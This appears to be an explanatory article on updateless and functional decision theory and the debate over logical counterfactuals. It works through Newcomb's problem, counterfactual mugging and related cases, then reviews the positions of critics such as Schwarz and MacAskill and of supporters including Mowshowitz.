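# Did updateless and functional decision theory settle counterfactuals? The disagreement among researchers, 2018 to 2024

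## What a counterfactual does in a decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. In most versions, the agent should score each available action by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products, then take the action with the highest score. But the agent takes only one action, so to score the others it needs to know what would happen if it took them. A statement about what would happen if something false were true is a counterfactual, and the main decision theories differ chiefly in the counterfactuals they use to score actions.

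Since 2009, researchers associated with the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed several new decision theories. MIRI studies decision theory because of its relevance to advanced AI. The best known of the new theories are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Some supporters of FDT call it correct, but Wei Dai, who originated UDT, wrote in 2023 that work on these theories had made decision theory more puzzling.

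### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and decision theorists still disagree about it. The figures below come from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), MIRI's main statement of FDT. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to leave box A. Nothing the agent does now will change what the boxes contain.

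Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action that gives the best expected outcome conditional on learning that one takes it. News that one has taken only box B is good news, because the predictor probably foresaw it:

- taking only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum in their passage on EDT, evidently a slip, since they have $990,000 for the same sum a little later.)

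Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that the agent should do so even when the act is a sign of bad outcomes that it does not cause. Taking both boxes is such an act, because it is evidence that box B is empty but does not make it empty. Let p be the agent's credence that box B is full. Since the choice has no effect on p, one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The second amount is $1,000 larger whatever p is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor can follow the same reasoning.

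The dollars are the same in both calculations, and so is the predictor's record. Yudkowsky and Soares write the common form of the sum as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and the hooked arrow stands for "if I did a, then o would come about". Everything in the formula is common ground except the arrow. Under EDT it means ordinary conditional probability: suppose that one learned of doing a, and revise every belief that this news bears on. Under CDT it means an intervention: set the action by hand, let the change run forward to its effects, and hold the rest of the world fixed, box B included.

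Neither reading is obviously right. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Someone who hears that she took the $1 would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Yet if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. Advice about what to do seems to need the second kind of statement, and EDT has only the first. The traditional illustration is the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. If smoking is worth $1,000 and survival $1,000,000, EDT yields the same two figures as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT follower gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a weakness in this well-known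 example. In a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so the correlation behind the calculation would not exist. They recommend that philosophers drop the case.

### When the "if" contradicts mathematics

For some agents, unlike those considered so far, "if I took both boxes" describes something that could not happen. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, so the same input always yields the same output, and it can read its own source code. Faced with Newcomb's problem, it returns "one box". Anyone with the program and enough time can derive that output, just as anyone can derive that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. There is no possible world in which this program returns "two boxes" on the same input. Yet to compare its options, the agent has to work out what would happen if it did.

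A counterfactual whose "if" part is mathematically false is a logical counterfactual; philosophers also use the words counterlogical and counterpossible. The sum that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their running example makes a plain case of one. Compare two suppositions:

- If this calculator displayed 3159 for 6288 + 1048, its circuits would be faulty, and other calculators would go on displaying 7336.
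- If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, every sound calculator in the world would display 3159.

The first supposition requires a broken calculator, and broken calculators exist. Only the second is a logical counterfactual, and it is hard to say how far its consequences should extend. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then subtracting 1048 from 3159 should give 6288, but by the ordinary rules it gives 2111. It is unclear whether 6288 and 2111 would then be the same number. Somebody has to decide which parts of arithmetic to keep, and the rules of arithmetic don't settle which. Standard logic makes the problem worse, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

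Both older readings of the arrow have problems here. A program that has worked out that it will return "one box" gives the other output a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined, so EDT cannot compare the two outputs. CDT's intervention produces a number, but it supposes that the output changes while the program and every accurate copy of it stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the broken calculator, where the agent imagines a display of 3159 while holding fixed that the sum is 7336. They prefer to suppose that the function itself had a different output, in which case the predictor, who worked out the same function in her head, would have made a different prediction. FDT is based on this idea, which is why a theory meant to recommend one box on principle needs logical counterfactuals.

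An agent that has not yet worked out its own output can treat both outputs as possible and assign a probability to each. It is in a state of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what it already knows. This approach depends, however, on the agent not reasoning too well about itself. The five-and-ten problem, which MIRI researchers set out in 2018, concerns an agent that goes wrong by proving things about its own choice.

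### Counterfactual mugging

Another puzzle is difficult even though nobody disputes what each action causes. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent was someone who would pay on tails.

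Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no return. Vladimir Nesov ruled out the easy ways to justify paying. Omega will never come back, so a reputation for paying has no value. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a contract in advance. Nesov also stipulated that the coin fell the same way in practically every branch of the quantum universe, so the agent can't justify paying as a way to help luckier copies in other branches. He left readers to decide whether giving up the $100 counts as winning.

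According to LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Once the agent has seen tails, the causal and evidential readings of "if I paid" give the same result, so a better account of causation or evidence will not remove the conflict. The conflict comes from Bayesian updating. When the agent sees tails, it lowers the probability of heads from one half to zero, so the $10,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying.

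An updateless agent keeps the heads branch in the sum at its original weight. Before taking any observation into account, it chooses the best policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. It then uses what it observes to look up its action in the plan. In this game the best policy includes "on tails, pay". Nesov's readers noticed at once that this result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. One commenter, Caspian, invented a counterpart to Omega called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, refusing is worth q × $10,000 and paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950, so paying is better only if q is below about one third. Other commenters replied that the agent in the story has met Omega, which makes No-mega a remote possibility. That reply is fair, but it relies on something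 the agent has learned, and an updateless agent still needs an account of which starting probabilities to use.

### From Dai's proposal to functional decision theory

Dai published his own proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. S must consider what would happen if it returned Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that calls S, or a logically equivalent routine, with input X would then receive Y. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it, so S can trace how each possible output would change the way the universe runs and choose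 the output whose consequences it prefers.

In this procedure, the agent never deletes the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai uses the counterfactual mugging as an example, with heads and tails swapped and $100 in hand at the start. If S pays, it ends with $0 on one side of the coin and, if Omega predicts well, $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it keeps $100 either way, so paying is better by an average of $4,950, which matches Nesov's figure.

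One component of the design was missing. To know how Omega's prediction varies with the output of S, the agent has to reason about what mathematics would be like if S returned something it may not in fact return, and Dai had no method for that. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the needed beliefs, and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. In February 2010 he revised the proposal so that the agent picks a whole policy instead of one output at a time, which is what UDT usually means now. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this version as a formula: for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

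EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

over the possible histories E, find the mapping with the highest score, and apply it to whatever input arrives. U(E) is the value of a history. M(f, E) is its weight on the supposition that the agent implements f, and Dai's missing subroutine would have to supply it.

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the LessWrong member AlephNeil (2010) put the theory far more simply. The agent chooses the strategy with the greatest expected utility by the prior probabilities instead of the updated ones, given that other beings may be able to see the strategy before the agent carries it out. AlephNeil acknowledged leaving out logical uncertainty entirely and thought the explanation did not need it. That is right for toy problems, because whoever draws the diagram has already specified what Omega would predict under each strategy. Outside toy problems, someone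 has to work out those predictions. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accordingly list policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two separate insights, and a person can be confident about policy selection without understanding logical counterfactuals.

Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing on the forum before he published it, tells an agent to choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation it implements. Yudkowsky gave this one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), written in the same month as Dai's post, in answer to a question from Dai. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) adds a node for the computation to causal diagrams and derives one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent still updates on what it observes, though, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual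 mugging* lists its answer to Omega as undefined. FDT descends from both TDT and Dai's proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the idea of choosing a function's output and name Dai's post among the forerunners. They mention in a footnote that their preferred version selects policies, although the formulas in their paper select single actions.

### Four meanings of "settled"

Somebody who calls these questions settled could mean that there are *agreed verdicts*, with informed people giving the same answers in the test problems. Supporters of UDT and FDT agree on many of these answers, such as taking one box, but there isn't much agreement outside that group. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) considers a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box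 ends up with a million dollars, but still considers their choice irrational.

Agreement on individual cases would not amount to a general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could do better than either CDT or EDT by following CDT on some days and EDT on others, but that person would have no principle for deciding the next case. They claim to add a single criterion that covers all the cases, and Dai's 2009 post also contains one.

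A decision rule can be clear even when nobody has a procedure for computing the counterfactuals it needs. Dai used his mathematical intuition subroutine as a placeholder for such a procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares require a diagram showing what depends on the output of the agent's decision function, and they describe deriving such a diagram from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Causal decision theorists are better placed, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Human readers of Newcomb's problem hardly notice that a procedure is missing, because the predictor's accuracy is given in the problem.

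The strongest claim would be a proof that one rule is uniquely correct. Such a proof needs a standard of correctness, and the obvious one, that the best rule makes its followers richest, needs qualification. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Its followers do badly almost everywhere, but they prosper if a reliable predictor decides to reward only them. Excluding such cases requires saying which problems are fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares have only an informal notion of fairness. They suggest that FDT may be the correct theory of rational choice, but they also write that they do not know whether it is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally.

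## Functional decision theory and the claim that it is correct

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as "a single simple decision rule" in *Functional Decision Theory* (revised May 2018). They say that someone who follows it does better than a CDT follower in Newcomb's problem, better than an EDT follower in the smoking lesion problem, and better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. The rule can be written in one line, but applying it requires a diagram of what depends on what, and they have no general method for drawing that diagram.

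### The rule

A CDT agent asks which of its physical acts would cause the best outcome, while an FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The answers can differ when something else runs the same procedure or contains an accurate model of it. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Soares answers an acquaintance's questions, summarizes FDT as choosing the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm".

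Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind this idea subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Where a CDT agent imagines a change in its act and the act's effects, an FDT agent imagines a change in the output of its decision function and in everything that subjunctively depends on that output. The formal rule is

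FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do(F = a) )

- P is the agent's probability distribution over how the world might be.
- G is a graph, with a node for each relevant fact and an arrow wherever one fact depends on another.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- A is the set of available actions, and a is one of them.
- V is the value of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- F is the node in G that stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on the inputs P, G and x. (Yudkowsky and Soares write it as an underlined "FDT(P, G, x)".)
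- do(F = a) is an operation that Judea Pearl devised for causal graphs. The agent sets F to a, follows the arrows leading out of F, recalculates every node they reach, and leaves the other nodes alone.
- argmax picks the action for which the expected value is highest.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the definition's apparent circularity does no harm. The graph contains a node for the output of a function that takes the graph as input, but a program can contain a complete description of itself, and the agent can have a node for its output without yet knowing what the output is.

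In the same notation, the rule for CDT is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )

where Act is the agent's physical action and Obs = x means that the agent has updated on its observations. An FDT agent sets a different node, one that lies upstream of the act. It also uses its observations differently. Instead of updating on x, it uses x to pick which node to set, since its function may return one output on seeing x and another on seeing something else. If the agent's act is correlated with other facts only because it causes them, FDT, CDT and EDT all lead to the same choice.

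### Twins and a hitchhiker

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but neither can influence the other.

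An FDT agent's graph has one node F for the decision function, with arrows to her own act and her twin's. She expects $1,000,000 if she sets F to "cooperate", which makes both of them cooperate, and $1,000 if she sets it to "defect", which makes both defect. She therefore cooperates, and so does her twin.

A CDT agent treats the probability that her twin cooperates as fixed when she chooses her own act. She calculates that defecting earns her $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever that probability is, just as taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in Newcomb's problem. Both twins reason this way, so they both defect and get $1,000 each. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

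EDT followers cooperate too, because their cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate, so this problem gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. The two theories recommend different actions in Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, followers of CDT and EDT both see payment as only a loss of $1,000. If they can foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

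An FDT agent who has reached the city still compares two outputs of the function that she runs on arrival. Suppose that the driver judges correctly 99 times in 100 whichever output it is:

- pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

So she pays. Both calculations include a death in the desert that she knows has not happened, because she has not updated on her arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of CDT or EDT would gladly have made a binding commitment in advance to pay, and that an FDT agent acts as she would have committed to act, without needing the contract.

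Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box when both boxes are transparent and full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They attribute this difference to the framing, since death in the desert is vivid and the driver has saved the agent's life, and they conclude that these intuitions deserve little trust. Someone who feels sure about taking both boxes could instead conclude from the same equivalence that the reason to pay the driver is moral and has nothing to do with getting the most money.

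### The same odds with two different graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Allan Gibbard and William Harper with observing that changing the labels turns Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion problem. In the version below, the numbers are also identical.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a sure $1,000 | taking only box B | refraining |
| Keeps the $1,000 | taking both boxes | smoking |
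| Chance of the $1,000,000 after giving up the $1,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of the $1,000,000 after keeping the $1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Arrow from the decision function to the $1,000,000 | yes, through the prediction | no |
| Choice under EDT | take one box | refrain |
| Choice under CDT | take both boxes | smoke |
| Choice under FDT | take one box | smoke |

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to her act and from F to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. Setting F to "one box" therefore raises the probability that box B is full to 99%, and setting it to "two boxes" lowers it to 1%. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT. In her graph for the smoking lesion, an arrow runs from F to her act, but none runs from F to the cancer. Setting F therefore doesn't change s, her probability of escaping cancer. Refraining is worth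 s × $1,000,000 and smoking is worth s × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she smokes.

In the paper's full model, the lesion changes people's preferences by making them love smoking, and preferences are an input to the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw two function nodes, one for an agent who likes smoking and one for an agent who mildly dislikes it, and the lesion determines which node controls the act. The agent cannot tell which of these agents she is. From the node that likes smoking, smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, because that node controls her act only if she has it. Her choice is the same as in the simple version.

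The same formula has the agent take both boxes if the arrow from F to the prediction is removed, and refrain from smoking if an arrow from F to the cancer is added. The probabilities in the table are the same in both columns, so she cannot infer the arrows from them. Whoever draws the graph has to know something more about predictors and lesions. Yudkowsky and Soares justify their arrows on the grounds that the predictor builds a model of the agent and works out what she will decide, whereas the cancer does not evaluate her decisions. Few people would dispute that description, but it depends on already knowing how the two cases work. A general theory needs a rule that covers cases where nobody has described the workings.

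Yudkowsky and Soares considered a more ambitious version of FDT that would have contained such a rule. It uses an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities for how the world would be if that sentence were true. The agent would apply it to the sentence "my decision function returns a" for each action a and compare the results. They could not say how to define this operator, so they gave the agent the graph G as an input instead. This made the formula usable in worked examples, but whoever constructs the graph must now solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

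They acknowledge that their formula "rests on shakier philosophical foundations" than the one for CDT, because nobody has done for other kinds of subjunctive dependence what Pearl did for causal arrows. They are not certain that anyone can do so satisfactorily within his framework.

In practice, the two kinds of arrow differ greatly in how directly they can be tested. An experimenter can test whether smoking causes cancer by randomly assigning people to smoke or not, but cannot make a fixed function return a different output. The nearest substitute is to send the predictor many agents with different decision functions and check whether her predictions vary with their choices. If they did, that would be good evidence that she tracks decisions. But the experiment only shows what she predicts for other functions, and the agent wants to know what she would have predicted if its own function had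 returned something else. Inferring this from the experiment requires a principle about which functions are relevantly alike.

### How far the calculator analogy reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence mainly through the example of calculators that display 7336 for 6288 + 1048. None of the calculators affects the others, but every display depends on the sum. A scribe in Paris who copies down the display of the calculator there depends causally on that calculator, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

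The analogy works well for perfect twins, who run the same function on the same input. It is less helpful for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares treat her mistakes like a calculator's malfunctions, such as those caused by a cosmic ray striking the circuits. On this account, she still computes the agent's function, but not quite reliably. A predictor could also reach 99% by computing something simpler than the agent's function. Similarly, an adding device that rounds each number to the nearest hundred before adding would display 7300 for 6288 + 1048. It is unclear whether it would still display 7300 if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Perhaps it would, because it calculates 6300 + 1000, which is a different sum. But people use the device because its answers stay close to the true ones, and on that view its answer should change when the true one does. The rules of arithmetic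 do not determine which view is right, and an agent facing a simplified model of herself needs to know.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way to avoid logical counterfactuals. An agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible, instead of asking what would happen if her own function had a different output. They reject the idea because the predictor is modelling the function that the agent really has. To keep the prediction matched to the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though the old function behaved like the new one, which is again a logical counterfactual.

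Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT lacks a satisfactory theory of what would follow if a function returned a different output. They call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time", but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also argue that an FDT agent has a narrower task than a mathematician, since she needs to know only how predictions and copies of her would differ if her function returned something else, and people seem able to reason about being predicted.

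The example of twin primes is weaker than it looks because nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true, so someone who supposes it false is exploring a possibility she has not ruled out. But an FDT agent has to suppose that her function returns "two boxes" even when she is nearly certain that it returns "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares give a better example elsewhere in the paper, where they say that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. That theorem has been proved, yet supposing it false still seems to have definite consequences. Some good examples support their view that humans have workable heuristics, but such heuristics fall short of a rule for drawing arrows.

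### Cheating death, and drawing the arrows

Soares also made the case for FDT with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017). They look for problems where the right answer is less controversial than in Newcomb's. In one, which they take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and has chosen to go to the same city. She values her life at $1,000, and travel is free. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin to choose her city, and Death cannot predict how it will land.

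The coin raises the agent's chance of living from zero to one half, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so she values at least one of the two cities at $500 or more and declines the coin. An FDT agent recognises that Death's choice depends on the output of her decision function, so she buys the coin.

Another of their problems adds a third destination, Mount Olympus, where the agent would die but enjoy a conversation with the gods. Taking the climb into account, dying there is worth $500 to her and surviving there is worth −$1. In either city, dying is worth nothing and surviving is worth $1,000. A CDT agent calculates that both cities are better than the mountain wherever Death is, so she goes to a city, dies and gets nothing. An FDT agent climbs the mountain, dies there and gets the equivalent of $500.

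*New paper* (2017), MIRI's announcement of this work, states that FDT outperforms all earlier theories "in every case" considered. That overstates the result, because an EDT agent also buys the coin and climbs the mountain, as Soares and Levinstein acknowledge. They use a blackmail problem against EDT. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either the agent's house is free of termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying is good news about the house, so an EDT agent pays. But being willing to pay doesn't keep termites away. An agent who is willing to pay gets the letter when the house is sound, and then loses $1,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. Soares and Levinstein can fairly claim that FDT is the only one of the three theories that gives the answer they favour in all of these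 problems.

The anonymous journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a case that tests where the arrows in the graph come from. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the agent has blue eyes and knows the predictor goes by eye colour alone. The manuscript says that an FDT agent will see no dependence between her decision and the prediction, and will take both boxes. That seems sensible. But a few pages earlier, it says that if Death is reliable, his choice depends on the agent's algorithm "regardless of the means he employs". He might just look her up in an appointment book. The eye-colour predictor is also reliable about blue-eyed people, in the sense that its forecasts for them nearly always come true. To distinguish the predictor from Death, one has to say that Death's forecast would have been different if the agent had decided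 differently, and that the predictor's would not. The graph was supposed to represent exactly this kind of counterfactual. In a footnote, the manuscript accepts that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, and adds that the agent's conditional probabilities reveal part of the answer.

In Andy Egan's psychopath button case, an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button. She is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Soares and Levinstein admit that FDT allows several graphs of this case. They prefer one in which being a psychopath consists in what one would decide in various circumstances, so an arrow runs from F to psychopathy and the agent doesn't press. A footnote mentions another graph, in which psychopathy bypasses deliberation and partly controls what people do.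 In that graph no arrow runs from F to psychopathy, so whether she should press depends on how likely she already was to be a psychopath.

The other case is the murder lesion, which James Joyce has discussed at length. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion found in 20% of people steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. In a group of 100, 16 people with the lesion and 8 without it would shoot, so two thirds of shooters miss and the average result of shooting is about −16.7.

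Soares and Levinstein rule out an arrow from the lesion to F, because F is the output of a fixed mathematical function on fixed inputs, which no lesion can alter. The lesion must therefore influence people's acts by some route that avoids F, and the original story doesn't specify one. In the version Soares and Levinstein work through, the lesion changes how likely people are to be hard-wired to shoot or to abstain regardless of what FDT recommends. Those who do follow FDT have the lesion no more often than anyone else, so for them shooting has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and they shoot. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that other ways of filling in the story produce different problems with different correct answers. They also grant that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors the decision can't affect.

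So the theory forbids some arrows into F, but the arrows out of F depend on the modeller's judgment. Both the 2017 paper and the manuscript contain the admission that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity", and that FDT needs a more developed one to succeed. Soares and Levinstein add that the correct graphs are clear in the problems they consider, and that under any acceptable theory all copies of a function will change together. They conclude in the manuscript that without such a theory, or a reformulation that doesn't need one, FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects".

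*The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020. In the abstract, Levinstein and Soares (2020) write that EDT and CDT face "counterexamples", whereas in 2017 they had written "fatal counterexamples". The removal of one word is weak evidence that they had become less confident, and an editor may have asked for the change.

### Correct, with open problems

Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter who had not helped to develop the theory, made a much stronger claim in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* (2026). He reviews Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and judgment the company wants its AI model Claude to have, and regrets that it does not explicitly discuss FDT. He writes that the theory has open problems but "it is correct, and the rival decision theories are wrong", and he finds all the arguments to the contrary quite poor. He expects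 readers to find this controversial, though no more so than an endorsement of virtue ethics. He supports his claim with the same three problems that Yudkowsky and Soares put first, and reports that Claude, when asked, affirms that FDT is clearly correct. Claude's answer adds little support, since it may simply reflect the views of FDT's supporters in its training text.

One reader replied that Mowshowitz had confused the claim that FDT is correct with the claim that the correct theory belongs to a broader family, logical decision theories. On this reader's understanding, MIRI's researchers are fairly confident of the second claim. All theories in the family have the agent choose as though determining the output of its algorithm, and FDT is one formalization among them, with known problems. The reader thought it would be dangerous to tell Claude to follow exactly FDT, and better to explain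 what a good decision theory should achieve. The reader also mentioned MUPI, a newer approach in which an agent is uncertain which program it is running and treats its own action as evidence about that. This allows the agent to take account of similar agents without using logical counterfactuals.

Given the distinction between a family and a formula, Mowshowitz could be claiming that an agent should ask which output of its decision function would be best, and that people who ask about physical acts or good news are asking the wrong question. He cannot mean that informed people agree on the verdicts, since Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* and William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* both reject some of them. He also cannot mean that the theory comes with a complete procedure, since he concedes the open problems. His claim could be true before anyone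 has worked out the details. Philosophers defended CDT in the 1970s and 1980s, well before Pearl's methods were available, and nobody thinks CDT was meaningless until then. But those philosophers could check their judgments against plenty of uncontroversial causal facts. FDT's supporters have copies and near-perfect simulations, but beyond those cases their own examples allow several graphs.

In their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful. They promise a concrete, step-by-step procedure to anyone who already has a probabilistic model of the world and a theory of subjunctive dependencies, and with that condition their claim to have found a general rule holds. They say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in every fair problem, meaning roughly one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem, and that they have failed to construct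 a fair problem in which FDT loses. In a footnote, they explain why this falls short of proof. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to her and would prefer to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of herself. But they have no principled way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. If a better theory exists, they expect it to extend FDT rather than return to the counterfactuals of CDT or EDT.

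Other writers were still arguing over these points in 2026. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, that logical counterfactuals can never be well defined, so FDT is not a definite theory, and that FDT also gives wrong answers. A theory has to be definite enough to give answers before those answers can be wrong, so the two objections are compatible only if the wrong answers come from cases where the graph is not in doubt, such as exact copies. A reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends FDT's answers as at least as good as those of CDT at nearly every level of abstraction, but its author leaves the objection about logical counterfactuals to people who know that research better.

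Bentham's Bulldog also says that a decision theory is about which choices are rational, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter called this tendentious and said that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, and that a significant number of them accept some form of FDT. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of the gap between academic decision theorists and LessWrong comes from different ideas of what the project is and what words such as "right" mean. Yudkowsky and Soares call a procedure "rational" only if a good theory would recommend that agents keep using it. CDT fails that test because it recommends that an agent who expects to meet predictors stop following it. A causal decision theorist can accept that recommendation and still hold that, once the boxes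 are filled, the rational choice is to take both.

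## Academic reviewers on the missing account of counterfactuals

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He later published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*. On 13 September 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, where it drew dozens of comments. Critics of FDT were still quoting both pieces in 2026.

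Schwarz and MacAskill judged FDT as a finished theory, which ought to tell an agent what to do. Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT who had read MacAskill's draft, replied that the theory's vagueness was partly deliberate. He understood MIRI's researchers to intend "FDT" as an umbrella term, with UDT as the more concrete illustration of what they meant. But Yudkowsky and Soares's paper gives a formula and claims that agents who follow FDT do better than their rivals, so the critics could reasonably ask what the formula implies.

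### Reasoning from an impossibility

Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how an FDT agent should work out the probabilities of outcomes under a mathematically impossible supposition. He says he knows of no good model for such suppositions.

One reviewer expects trouble partly because of how proofs by contradiction work. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a larger one, accepting whatever follows from the supposition, including contradictions. Suppose that FDT in fact returns "one box". An agent who reasoned the same way from "FDT returns two boxes" could derive that the opaque box would be empty, that it would hold a million dollars, and that it would hold a round square. She could not then calculate an expected value.

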